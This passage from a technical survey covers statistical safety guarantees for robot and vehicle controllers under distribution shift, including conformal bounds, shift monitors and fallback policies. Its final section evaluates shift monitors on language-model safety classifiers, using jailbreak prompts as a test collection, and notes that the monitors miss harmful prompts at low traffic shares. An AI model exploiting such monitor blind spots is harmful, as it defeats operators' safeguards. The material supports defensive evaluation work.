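A robust bound is more useful when engineers can observe the new states but not the model's errors in them. Suppose they count 20 wet roads among 100 independently chosen deployment states. With 95% confidence, the true share is below 28%, so the likelihood ratio is at most 2.8 and they can calibrate at about 3.6%. Reweighting would treat the 20% estimate as exact, whereas the ratio rule allows for the uncertainty in the count. The calculation assumes that wet and dry states in deployment each resemble their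 counterparts in calibration.

Rahaman and colleagues estimate the remaining shift in several ways. One is to compare real and generated errors directly, using a few runs from the current environment. Another is to calculate an upper limit from the diffusion model's accuracy, using held-out errors from that environment. This limit is on the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is a root-mean-square movement, so a small share of the probability could still move far. If the root-mean-square movement is 0.1, however, at most 4% of the probability moves by more than 0.5, because 0.1²/0.5² = 0.04. Engineers could then use the Lévy–Prokhorov bound with ε = 0.04.

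If Rahaman and colleagues have no data from the current environment, they combine data from the most similar known environments. This is reasonable for a traffic density between two recorded ones, but much less so for a density higher than any recorded.

A moderate underestimate of the shift may raise the limit on miscoverage by only a few percentage points. If engineers assume a total variation distance of 0.05 and the true distance is 0.08, the miscoverage is at most 13% instead of 10%. If they assume a largest ratio of 5 and the true value is 7, it is at most 14%. Cauchois and colleagues prove a similar result for the f-divergences they study.

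Engineers can also use the rules in reverse to calculate how large a shift an existing margin can withstand. A threshold that fails in 2% of calibration states keeps its miscoverage at or below 10% as long as no kind of state becomes more than five times as common. An operator may find it easier to judge whether that condition is realistic than to predict the exact shift. That judgement can be wrong, however, and the condition fails if a kind of state appears that was absent from calibration, because the ratio of its new frequency to its old one is infinite.

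When the controller causes the shift, a wider margin can create a larger shift than the one it was meant to cover, as in the example with the reversed action. Rahaman and colleagues leave shifts caused by other agents' responses to the robot for future work. If engineers limit how much the policy may change, they can calculate a limit on the shift instead of guessing one.

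## Can the controller be changed without losing the guarantee?

Engineers who change a controller know exactly what they changed, even though they don't know how the machine will respond. This makes a shift caused by a new policy easier to limit than one caused by rain or heavier traffic. They can test the new policy from scratch, use the old runs to bound its errors, or restrict how much more often it may choose an action than a safe policy does.

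### Testing a frozen policy

The simplest method is to stop changing the policy and count how often it fails. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) does this for a learned filter that switches between a task policy and a safe policy, as ACoFi does. The task policy acts when its action would lead to a state where V, a learned estimate of safety, exceeds a bound q.

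The researchers calibrated q on 10,000 states by measuring how much V overestimated the safety that the safe policy then achieved. They had recorded those states with a filter that switched when V fell to 0, whereas the final filter switches when V falls to q. The final filter therefore visits different states, and the researchers acknowledge that this can invalidate the calibration.

To get a guarantee anyway, they freeze the whole filter, including q, and run it from N new starting states drawn at random from the deployment distribution. If k of these runs end in failure, their theorem describes the probability that a new run stays safe by the distribution

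Beta(N − k, k + 1).

If none of N runs fails, the 95% lower confidence bound on the probability that a run is safe is 0.05^(1/N). It therefore takes 59 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs are safe, and 29 to show that at least 90% are.

The Beta distribution in the theorem can only describe uncertainty about a frozen policy's true probability of staying safe, because that probability is a fixed number. The proof also uses an α chosen after the failures are counted, although the conformal result it relies on requires α to be fixed beforehand. The lower limits are still valid because they are identical to the Clopper–Pearson limits, which are standard confidence bounds for a proportion.

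This test measures safety directly, so it doesn't need an accurate model or a limit on the shift. In the example with the reversed action, a single run would have revealed the problem. But the test requires running a policy that may be unsafe. This is usually done in a simulator, and the guarantee then applies to the simulator.

Tabbara and colleagues simulated a car overtaking a slower vehicle while another approaches. The task policy alone crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Five filters, trained from different random starting weights, reduced this failure rate to between 2% and 22% at α = 0.06. A combination of all five failed in 2 of 50 runs, so the 95% lower confidence bound on its safety rate is about 88%.

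A smaller α raises q, so the safe policy takes over earlier. This should make the car safer, but the failure rate did not fall steadily as α decreased. Tabbara and colleagues think this is likely because fifty runs are few and because an early takeover puts the safe policy in states far from danger, which were rare in its training. At α = 0.06, the filter with the largest q had the most failures and the one with the smallest q the fewest. An engineer who has certified one setting therefore can't assume that a more cautious setting is also safe.

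Each change to the policy restarts the count of clean runs. Trying several settings and keeping the best also weakens the result, because the best one may have done well by luck. An engineer who tests ten settings can correct for this by dividing the 5% error allowance among them, but each setting then needs 104 clean runs instead of 59.

### Using old runs to limit the new errors

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues transfer a guarantee from one policy to the next, for planning among other agents in their 2025 paper and for safety filters in their 2026 paper. Both papers use adversarially robust conformal prediction, which Gendler and colleagues introduced in 2022 to protect predictions against altered inputs. Here, the alteration is the change of policy. If that change can raise the score by at most M, adding M to the conformal bound preserves its coverage.

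The proof compares two runs from the same starting state, one under the old policy and one under the new. Let q be the bound calibrated on the old policy's runs.

1. The old run's score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α.
2. The new run's score is at most M higher than the old one.
3. The new score is therefore at most q + M with probability at least 1 − α.

The engineers don't have to carry out both runs, but new runs must start from the same distribution of states as before. Unlike reweighting, the method works even if the two policies have no states or actions in common, as long as M is known.

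The difficulty is that M depends on the new policy, which depends on the new margin, which has to include M. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this with a constant κ that limits how strongly the errors respond to the margin. Changing the margin from r_j to r may change the score from any starting state by at most κ|r − r_j|. The next margin is then the smallest r that satisfies

r ≥ q + κ|r − r_j|.

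For κ < 1, the solution is

r_{j+1} = (q + κr_j)/(1 + κ) if q < r_j,
r_{j+1} = (q − κr_j)/(1 − κ) if q ≥ r_j.

In one of their simulations, a quadcopter flies among five others and keeps a certain distance from their predicted paths. The researchers started with a margin of 8 m and set κ = 0.6. The first calibration gave q ≈ 1.31 m, so the next margin was

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m.

Reducing the margin by 4.18 m could raise the errors by up to 0.6 × 4.18 ≈ 2.51 m. Adding this to 1.31 m gives a new margin of 3.82 m. The researchers then recorded new flights with this margin and recalibrated. After five updates, the margin was about 1.02 m, and coverage had stayed above the 90% target.

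Increasing a margin is harder than reducing it. The next table shows the updated margin when the current one is 2.

| κ | Next margin if q = 1.6 | Next margin if q = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.69 | 2.43 |
| 0.8 | 1.78 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 1.93 | none |

If κ is 1 or more, a larger margin may raise the errors by at least as much as the protection it adds, so no increase is certain to be enough. In the example with the reversed action, κ is at least 2, and the update correctly finds no valid margin. The margin can still be reduced when κ is large, but only by a small amount. This favours starting with a margin that is too large, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do in the planning paper.

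The guarantee also applies to only one update at a time. For each update, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, so with δ = 0.05, the permitted failure probabilities of 20 updates add up to 100%. For 95% confidence that all 20 guarantees hold, the engineers could set δ to 0.0025. With α = 0.1, each update would then need at least 300 calibration runs instead of 150.

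### Simulated pedestrians, pendulums and mazes

A simulation of a car and a pedestrian gives the clearest case for the added term. The simulation pushes the pedestrian away from the car, at half the maximum speed when they are one unit apart and at a tenth of it when they are three units apart. The predictor does not account for this reaction, so its errors grow as a smaller margin lets the car come closer.

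Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues found that when they recalibrated naively, without the added term, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early episodes and recovered only once the margin settled. With the added term, coverage stayed at the 90% target while the margin shrank to about 0.78. A fixed margin of about 0.54, calibrated without a reaction from the pedestrian, also had almost no coverage.

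In other systems the shift hardly matters. The 2026 paper tests a controller that has to balance a pendulum upright. The controller uses a control Lyapunov function, which measures distance from the target state, and forces this distance to decrease. The margin protects the decrease against model error. After ten episodes, the margin was 0.5271 when calibrated once, 0.5272 with naive recalibration and 0.5282 with the limited update. Coverage was 98%, 99% and 100% respectively, and all three controllers kept every run stable. Without a margin, only 36% of runs were stable.

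The maze is between these two cases. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulate a robot that crosses a plane with 17 circular obstacles. The model predicts that the robot moves exactly as commanded, but near an obstacle its true motion is turned to one side. The experiment had 20 episodes, each with 200 calibration runs and 500 evaluation runs of 12 seconds. The target coverage was 90%, and κ was 0.3. These are the results from the last episode:

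| Method | Margin | Coverage | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated once | 2.246 | 66.8% | 100% |
| Naively recalibrated | 2.336 | 87.2% | 100% |
| Limited update | 2.380 | 99.8% | 100% |

Without a margin, 73.8% of runs ended in a collision, so the filter needed a margin. All three margins were large enough to prevent collisions. With a frozen policy, 500 collision-free runs give 95% confidence that the policy is safe in at least 99.4% of runs, even for the controller whose error bound failed in a third of its runs.

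The correction for an unlucky calibration set probably explains the 99.8% coverage better than the added term does. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 200 runs, the correction selects the 198th smallest score, which is close to the 99% quantile. The added term is κ times the change in the margin, so it disappears once the margin settles, which happened within about two episodes.

The naive result is harder to explain because both recalibration methods settle where r = q, so they should reach the same margin if they use the same quantile. The naive margin may not have settled, or it may have come from a lower quantile. The scores must be close together, since a difference of 0.044 in the margin corresponds to almost 13 percentage points of coverage. The maze therefore shows that a margin calibrated once can lose coverage, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the limited update.

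### Was κ derived or chosen?

The guarantee requires κ to be a true upper limit. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues define it as κ = β_T · L_U, where L_U limits how much the action changes per unit of margin and β_T limits how much the score changes per unit of action. They derive

β_T = L_{ε,u} + (L_{ε,x} + L_{ε,u}L_π) · L_u(e^{ΛT} − 1)/Λ, with Λ = L_x + L_uL_π.

Each L is a Lipschitz constant:

- L_{ε,x} and L_{ε,u} limit how fast the model error changes with the state and with the action.
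- L_x and L_u do the same for the machine's true motion.
- L_π limits how fast the policy's action changes with the state.

The exponential appears because differences can build up. A slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, where the policy chooses another action, and so on until the run ends at time T.

The maze study lists κ = 0.3 as an experimental parameter, without a derivation. The formula would give a far larger value. Away from the obstacles, the robot moves as commanded, so L_u is at least 1, and its action changes by 0.6 per unit of distance, so L_π is at least 0.6. Over 12 seconds, β_T is therefore at least

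L_{ε,u} · e^(0.6 × 12) ≈ 1,340 · L_{ε,u}.

When an obstacle constraint is active, the action changes by one unit per unit of margin, so L_U is at least 1. For κ to be 0.3, the model error could change by at most about 0.0002 per unit of action, but it changes by about 0.55 at the edge of the strongest obstacle. By the formula, κ is therefore in the hundreds, and doubling the horizon would multiply the exponential factor by another 1,340.

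The value of 0.3 could still be right, because the formula uses only the size of the policy's response and ignores its direction. The robot's usual policy steers every run towards the same goal, which tends to bring different runs together, so the real sensitivity may be much lower than the formula's estimate. But the good results don't prove that 0.3 is an upper limit, and without one the theorem does not apply to the experiment.

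The value 0.3 is also just below 1/3, and the researchers can prove that the margins converge up to sampling error when κ < 1/3. The pendulum used κ = 0.8 and the quadcopter 0.6, and their margins settled even though the proof doesn't cover those values. The coverage guarantee doesn't require κ < 1/3.

Engineers can estimate β_T from data instead and add the estimate's failure probability to δ. Like any Lipschitz constant estimated from data, it can be too low. Engineers can also compute how much the policy changes for each candidate margin and search for the smallest margin that is large enough. This replaces L_U with a direct calculation but still needs β_T. In the pedestrian simulation, both versions reached the same margin.

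### Limiting the likelihood ratio to a safe policy

If both policies choose their actions at random with known probabilities, the engineers can calculate the likelihood ratio between them exactly. Weighting methods that use this ratio originally gave an error bound for a policy chosen in advance. For feedback covariate shift, where the new inputs depend on the old data, Fannjiang and colleagues weight each example by the probability that the design algorithm would have proposed it if fitted to all the other examples. Their 2022 result covers a single round of design.

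In 2024, Drew Prinster and colleagues extended the approach to any joint distribution of the data, including data collected over many rounds in which each policy depends on earlier results. The weight of an example is the total probability of all orderings in which it comes last. Twenty examples have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, so in practice the weights have to be approximated.

Neither method's guarantee covers a policy that engineers chose using its bounds. If they estimate the risk of many policies and pick the most ambitious one that looks safe, they will tend to pick one whose estimated risk is too low by chance. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) make the choice of policy part of the calibration.

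Their method starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most α, and a new policy π that performs better but may be unsafe. A number β controls the compromise between them:

π_β(action) ∝ min(π(action), β · π₀(action)).

A small β gives the safe policy, and a large β gives the new one. Suppose a car chooses how large a gap to leave when it overtakes, and overtaking is unsafe 1% of the time with a large gap, 5% with a medium gap and 30% with a small one. The safe policy chooses these gaps with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the new policy with 20%, 40% and 40%.

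| β | Large gap | Medium gap | Small gap | True risk | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (safe policy) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 67% | 30% | 3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 40% | 54% | 6% | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| 40 (new policy) | 20% | 40% | 40% | 14.2% | 17.5% |

The engineers don't know the true risk, so they estimate it by reweighting the safe policy's recorded outcomes. The table assumes 1,000 recorded manoeuvres in exactly the expected proportions. The estimate also includes the next manoeuvre, with the largest possible weight and worst possible outcome, so it is slightly too high.

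With α = 5%, the search proceeds as follows.

1. Start at the smallest β, where the policy is the safe one.
2. Increase β step by step and estimate the risk each time.
3. Stop when the estimate first exceeds α, and keep the last value that passed.

In the table, the search stops at β = 3 and keeps β = 2. The search direction matters because the risk need not rise steadily with β. A search that started from the new policy could accept a large β because its risk estimate was low by chance, even if smaller values would fail. More data would allow a larger β, and with about 5,700 recorded manoeuvres, β = 3 would also pass.

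The car can then use rejection sampling to choose its actions. It draws an action from π and accepts it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π), drawing again after each rejection. For β = 2, it accepts all large gaps it draws, 45% of medium ones and 5% of small ones. It needs 2.5 draws per manoeuvre on average.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than α. If losses lie between 0 and B, the average loss is at most

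α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where ε limits the average relative change in β when one data point is replaced by another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem assumes exact weights, whereas the algorithm approximates them. It also assumes that the situations in which the policy acts keep the same distribution.

### From designing molecules to driving cars

Prinster and colleagues report experiments on three tasks, but the first tests only a related method for choosing a threshold. A language model answered medical questions, and the method removed claims with low confidence scores to limit the share of false claims among those that remained. Raising the threshold can increase this share. If an answer has ten claims, two of them false, and a stricter threshold removes five true ones, the share rises from 20% to 40%. Across 25 random splits of the data, the method kept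 the average share at or below every target. It also retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

The second task used policy control to choose which examples a model should learn from, in data sets on robot arms, airfoils and healthcare. Some examples were classed as forbidden, and these could make up at most 20% of the choices. The method kept to this limit while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without the limit, perhaps because the unrestricted policy wasted choices on forbidden examples.

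In the third task, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without control, the share of invalid sequences soon rose above 80%. Policy control kept the share near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit. An invalid sequence only wastes an evaluation here, so results at these limits are little evidence of how well the method would work at the much lower failure rates that a vehicle needs.

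Driving also violates the assumption about situations, because each action changes the states the car encounters next. Engineers could treat the starting state as the situation and a whole sequence of planned actions as one choice. But the ratios at each step would then multiply, as they do when engineers reweight whole runs.

The limit on β also means that the combined policy can never choose an action that the safe policy gives zero probability. If the safe policy always brakes with the same force in a given state, the combined policy must too. For this method to improve a car's controller, the car must already have a safe controller that varies its actions at random and sometimes takes the actions that the engineers want to use more often.

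## How can a deployed system detect the shift and respond?

Most of the guarantees described so far depend on a condition that can fail while the machine is running. Wet roads may become more than five times as common as they were in calibration, or the brakes may wear. The operator then needs a monitor that detects the change and a response that keeps the machine safe until engineers can recalibrate.

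### What can a monitor measure?

The inputs are the easiest to monitor because they are available immediately. A car that enters a rainy region records more wet-road readings, and comparing its readings with the calibration data can reveal this change before many errors have occurred. But a change in the inputs doesn't always reduce coverage, as with the straight road, where only the car's position changed. Monitoring the inputs also can't detect a change in how the machine responds, such as one caused by a worn brake.

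A monitor can instead use the model's outputs, such as its predictions or the disagreement among several models. These are also available immediately, and changes in features that the model ignores don't affect them. But they won't reveal a change in how the car behaves if the model keeps making its old predictions.

Errors are the most direct evidence because the bound is a claim about them. They reflect changes in both the mix of states and the machine's response. But the controller can compute an error only after the outcome, so some misses occur before any alarm. The overall miss rate can also look normal while the misses are concentrated in the most dangerous states.

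### A two-sample test on a sliding window

A simple monitor compares the last w values of some quantity with a fixed reference sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|,

where F(s) is the share of values at or below s. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the car measures road wetness, the window holds 100 readings, and the threshold is 0.3. If the share of wet roads rises from 10% to 50%, D eventually reaches about 0.4, but it rises gradually because most readings in the window are old at first. After k steps in the new place, D is about 0.4 × k/100, so the alarm comes after about 75 steps, or 7.5 seconds at ten steps a second. In that time, the original bound fails about 22 times instead of the permitted 7 or 8. If the share rises only to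 30%, D settles near 0.2 and the alarm may never come, although the miss rate has doubled to 20%.

A shorter window can reveal a shift sooner, but D fluctuates more, so the threshold must be higher. The engineers must also allow for repeated testing. If they apply a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to 100 independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%. One remedy is to run the monitor on many recorded streams that contain no shift, note the largest D in each, and choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. This limits false alarms only for streams of about the same length.

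### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale limits the probability of a false alarm over any length of time. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains it as a game in which a gambler bets that the data have shifted.

1. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. For each new example, the monitor computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of all n + 1 scores that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. An unusually large error gives a p-value near 0.
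3. The bettor's wealth changes by the factor 1 + ε(p − 0.5). The bettor has to choose ε before the p-value appears: −1 is a bet on small p-values, 1 is a bet on large ones, and 0 is no bet.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches c.

If the examples are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The factor then averages 1 for every choice of ε, so the bettor can't expect to make money. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1/c. With c = 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

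A shift might make p-values below 0.1 three times as common, so that they occur in 30% of cases, and leave the others evenly spread. A bettor who always chooses ε = −1 would then typically gain about 5% per example and reach a wealth of 100 after about 97 examples. Without a shift, the same bet breaks even on average, but only because a few large gains offset many small losses. It typically loses about 4% per example, so almost nothing would be left to bet with after a long quiet period. Prinster and colleagues therefore divide the wealth among the three bets and keep moving some of it between them.

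Consecutive steps of a drive aren't exchangeable, so a martingale that treats each step as an example can raise an alarm even when there is no shift. If engineers count each whole run as one example instead, an alarm that takes 97 examples will take 97 runs.

### Telling harmless shifts from harmful ones

An ordinary martingale responds to any departure from exchangeability, even one that makes the errors smaller. WATCH instead computes weighted p-values, using likelihood ratios that a classifier estimates from the inputs. If the weights correctly describe the new mix of inputs, the p-values stay evenly spread and the martingale tends not to grow. An alarm is therefore evidence that the weights are wrong or that the relation between input and outcome has changed.

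A second martingale monitors only the inputs, using each input's distance to its nearest neighbour as the score. When it rises far enough, the method starts to estimate weights. The two martingales together suggest a cause:

| Input martingale | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| quiet | quiet | no shift detected |
| high | quiet | covariate shift that the weights can handle |
| high | alarm | covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
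| quiet | alarm | changed relation between input and outcome |

The diagnosis can be wrong when two changes coincide. If it starts to rain just as the brakes wear out, both martingales rise and the method classifies the change as an extreme covariate shift.

A test on medical spending data introduced a harmless shift after 500 of 3,000 test examples. Ordinary conformal prediction intervals covered more than their 90% target, but the ordinary martingale still raised an alarm. The weighted martingale didn't, and the weighted intervals became narrower while keeping their coverage. On images, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness, and did so only at the highest level, when 70% of the images were distorted.

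Prinster and colleagues also changed the relation between input and outcome and counted how many examples passed before an alarm. They compared the weighted martingale with methods by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track the miss rate directly. The strict alarm rule limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, while the looser rule required only an average of at least 20,000 examples before a false alarm.

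| Data set | Martingale, strict rule | Miss rate, strict rule | Martingale, looser rule | Miss rate, looser rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was at least three times as fast under the strict rule but lost most of that advantage under the looser one. Even the fastest method needed about 100 examples with known outcomes, a long delay if each miss could cause an accident.

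The latest version of the paper also corrects its theory. The weighted p-values are independent only if each new example does not depend on the order of earlier examples, though it may depend on their values. Independent examples whose distribution changes once meet this condition, but successive states of a car don't, because each state depends mainly on the one before it.

### Switching to a safer policy

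An alarm is useful only if the controller has something safer to do. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, switch between a fast policy and a safe one according to a conformal bound that rises after each miss and falls after each hit. In their simulated motorway, a network predicts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps later, on a scale from 0 (far away) to 1 (touching). The safe policy takes over when

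predicted closeness + current bound ≥ threshold.

The researchers trained the network and both policies at 20 to 30 m/s, then let the car go faster. A run ended at the first collision or after 40 seconds.

| Permitted speeds | Fast policy: average run | Fast policy: average speed | Switching: average run | Switching: average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m/s | 33.6 s | 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s | 24.2 m/s |
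| 20–40 m/s | 19.4 s | 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s | 23.9 m/s |
| 20–50 m/s | 13.3 s | 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s | 25.3 m/s |

The switching policy was safer partly because it drove more slowly. But when Huang and colleagues varied the threshold, it drove faster than equally long-running versions that used other uncertainty measures. Its average speed stayed within the training range even when the car could go much faster, so the fallback kept it mostly in familiar conditions.

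The theoretical guarantee assumes that when the bound stays high for long enough, the policy's behaviour brings the miss rate below α. This is plausible for many robots because slowing down often makes prediction easier. The assumption would fail in the example with the reversed action, where a larger margin causes larger errors. As with ACI, the guarantee covers only the long-run miss rate and requires observed outcomes.

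Huang and colleagues also trained a policy that received the bound as an input and had to learn when to act cautiously. At permitted speeds of up to 50 m/s, its runs lasted only 20.1 seconds on average. They suspect that the policy never learned how to respond to a large bound because the bound was always small during training. A fixed switching rule doesn't have to learn this response.

They then tested switching on a four-legged robot that loses track of its position when it moves too fast. The robot slowed down when the predicted risk plus the bound was high. It followed its path more accurately than when it used the prediction alone, but usually took longer. These results come from only three repetitions of each path.

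### Falling back when models disagree

A controller that waits for errors may react too late to a pedestrian who suddenly changes direction. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, use an earlier signal, the disagreement among ten small networks that predict where the pedestrian will go. The controller measures the spread of their predictions in the direction where they disagree most and compares it with a conformal threshold.

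Below the threshold, the car plans around the average prediction. Above it, the car avoids every position that the pedestrian could reach at an assumed maximum speed. At 3 m/s, for example, these positions form a circle with a radius of 9 m after three seconds.

The researchers ran 20 simulations for each controller. In the ordinary case, the pedestrian followed a recorded path. In the other, the pedestrian walked normally for 1.3 seconds and then ran straight at the car.

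| Controller | Car passed an ordinary pedestrian | Avoided a pedestrian who ran at it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictions only | 70% | no |
| Learned predictions with a conformal margin | 60% | no |
| Worst-case positions only | never | yes |
| Switching between predictions and worst case | 60% | yes |

The conformal margin failed because it was calibrated on ordinary pedestrians. The switching controller had no collisions in 20 runs, but that result is still compatible with a collision rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

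The detector built by Contreras and colleagues raised a false alarm in 4.4% of ordinary cases, close to the intended 4%, and correctly flagged 91.3% of unfamiliar ones. Conformal calibration guarantees the false-alarm rate but not detection, because networks trained on the same data may all make the same wrong prediction in a new situation. In a test with a much larger traffic predictor, the false-alarm rate rose to 13.9% because one flagged step was enough to flag a whole trajectory. They acknowledge that the fallback may be too conservative in crowds.

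The fallback must also still be possible when the alarm is raised. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) proposes building this requirement into ordinary driving.

The controller only makes plans from which the machine can still reach a recovery set, a group of states where a simple backup policy can keep it safe without the learned perception system. For a car, this could mean always leaving enough room to stop.

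### Stopping before the policy goes wrong

Disagreement can also provide a guarantee on missed detections, but this requires data from the new environment. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a policy that imitates an expert and may stop at any time. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the old environment, but only the expert's states in the new one. For example, dashcam videos from another city show where good drivers go but not how they steer.

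Many policies may match every recorded action but still differ in unfamiliar states. The method runs one of them and uses a few others as validators. It stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action.

A small number of validators is enough because of a ranking argument like the one behind conformal prediction. If 21 policies are drawn at random from the same distribution, then by symmetry each has at most a 1/21 chance of disagreeing with the driving policy before any of the other 20 do. A game-theoretic argument extends this bound to every fixed policy that fits the recordings, including the unknown expert's. So with 20 suitably chosen validators, the driving policy will rarely depart from the expert's before any validator disagrees with it.

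Goel and colleagues prove that the resulting policy rarely stops in the old environment and does little worse than the expert before it stops in the new one. The basic result assumes that the expert follows the same rule in both environments. It also ignores what happens after the policy stops, so it is useful only where stopping is safe, which rules out cases such as a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

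### Training a filter to avoid unfamiliar states

Engineers can also train a safety filter to keep the machine near its data, so that it seldom needs a fallback. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, do this by changing how a neural network learns a barrier function B. For each safe recorded state, they sample random actions, predict the next state x′ for each one, and add the following penalty to the training loss:

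τ ln Σ exp(B(x′)/τ).

For a small τ, this is close to the largest value of B among the predicted states. Training therefore pushes down high values of B, while other terms in the loss keep B positive in states known from the recordings to be safe. Unfamiliar states end up with low values, so the filter steers away from them much as it does from obstacles.

In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, using overhead images. The table gives the share of runs with a collision, out of 50 for each combination of controller and filter.

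| Filter | Two learned controllers | One hand-designed controller | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | not reported | not reported |
| Ordinary learned barrier function | 11% | 20% | 14% |
| Barrier function with the new penalty | 0% | 4% | 1.3% |
| Barrier function that treats unlikely actions as unsafe | 12% | 80% | 34.7% |

With the learned controllers, 95% of runs reached the goal without a filter, 90% with the new filter and 73% with the ordinary one. The last row shows that the results depend on how "unfamiliar" is defined. The method in that row labels a state unsafe if it results from an action that the recorded policy would rarely choose. In a simpler navigation test, many of these states overlapped with safe recorded ones, so the network received contradictory labels.

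In a simulated swimming task, the ordinary filter raised the average safety cost from 1.49 to 2.34, while the filter with the new penalty lowered it to 0.59. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the shift between training and deployment may be larger in this task. Their method has no formal guarantee, and its penalty relies on a learned model to predict where the unfamiliar actions lead.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy apply a similar idea to filters that work with a compressed description of camera images. They give every unfamiliar transition a negative safety value, as if it were a failure. A state's safety value also depends on later states, so the filter can learn to avoid a familiar state that leads to an unfamiliar one. During operation, the filter intervenes if model uncertainty about the proposed action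 exceeds a threshold or if the predicted safety value is too low.

### Safety classifiers for language models

Covariate shift also affects the classifiers that screen text for language models. Such a classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, and the operator blocks the prompt if that probability exceeds a set limit. The mix of prompts changes as users adopt new phrases, languages or tricks. Operators rarely learn the correct labels soon enough to monitor errors, so they have to monitor the classifier's inputs and outputs instead.

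Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tests a sliding-window KS monitor on the estimated probabilities. The study covers four classifiers: two with 86 million parameters each, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion, and ShieldGemma with 9 billion. Each stream contains 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections, such as paraphrased harmful requests, prompts in Singlish, or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). Running each combination with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 prompts gives 800 test cells.

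The monitor succeeded in 694 cells (86.8%), meaning it raised an alarm after the shift began and none on a matching stream without a shift. All 800 shifted streams eventually set off an alarm, so the 106 failures were false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, but it varied by combination from about 24 for one small classifier on jailbreaks to about 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

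Leong cautions that the benchmark measures how well a monitor detects a constructed change in the classifier's outputs, not a loss of accuracy. The prompts before the shift were harmless and those after it were mostly harmful, so a classifier that correctly gives the harmful prompts a high probability triggers the alarm. The monitor also raised alarms on a collection in which 200 of the 300 examples contained only harmless text because the software had cut off long texts after 1,000 characters.

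Ordinary variety in harmless prompts can also cause false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, the false-alarm rate of one classifier's monitor rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%. Monitors can also miss harmful prompts that make up only a small share of the traffic. In a simulation, the KS monitor detected them reliably only when their share was at least 20%. A cumulative-sum test, which adds up small deviations over time, detected them at a share of 4%, but only after about 930 prompts. Two runs of that test on mixed traffic gave contradictory false-alarm rates, so its reliability there is unknown.

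### When the estimated weights collapse

Leong also tested whether reweighting could restore coverage after an alarm. Conformal prediction gives each prompt a set of possible labels, and coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is in the set. The classifier abstains if the set contains both labels or neither. A logistic model estimates the weights from embeddings, the lists of numbers that the classifiers use to represent text. The method clips every weight to between 0.1 and 10.

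For three of the four classifiers, the weighting had no effect because every weight fell to the lower limit of 0.1. The embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and there were only a few hundred examples, so the logistic model could separate old and new prompts perfectly. It therefore gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of coming from deployment. Because the weights were equal, the effective sample size was the full 300, which is normally a good sign, so an operator who checked only that number would have missed the failure.

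This can happen partly by chance. In a control test, Leong split unshifted prompts at random into two groups and trained the logistic model to tell them apart. For one small classifier, the logistic model reached 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than guessing on new data. Engineers can use the same check to test whether estimated weights reflect a real difference.

Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they vary most kept the weights from collapsing for both large classifiers. On jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128.

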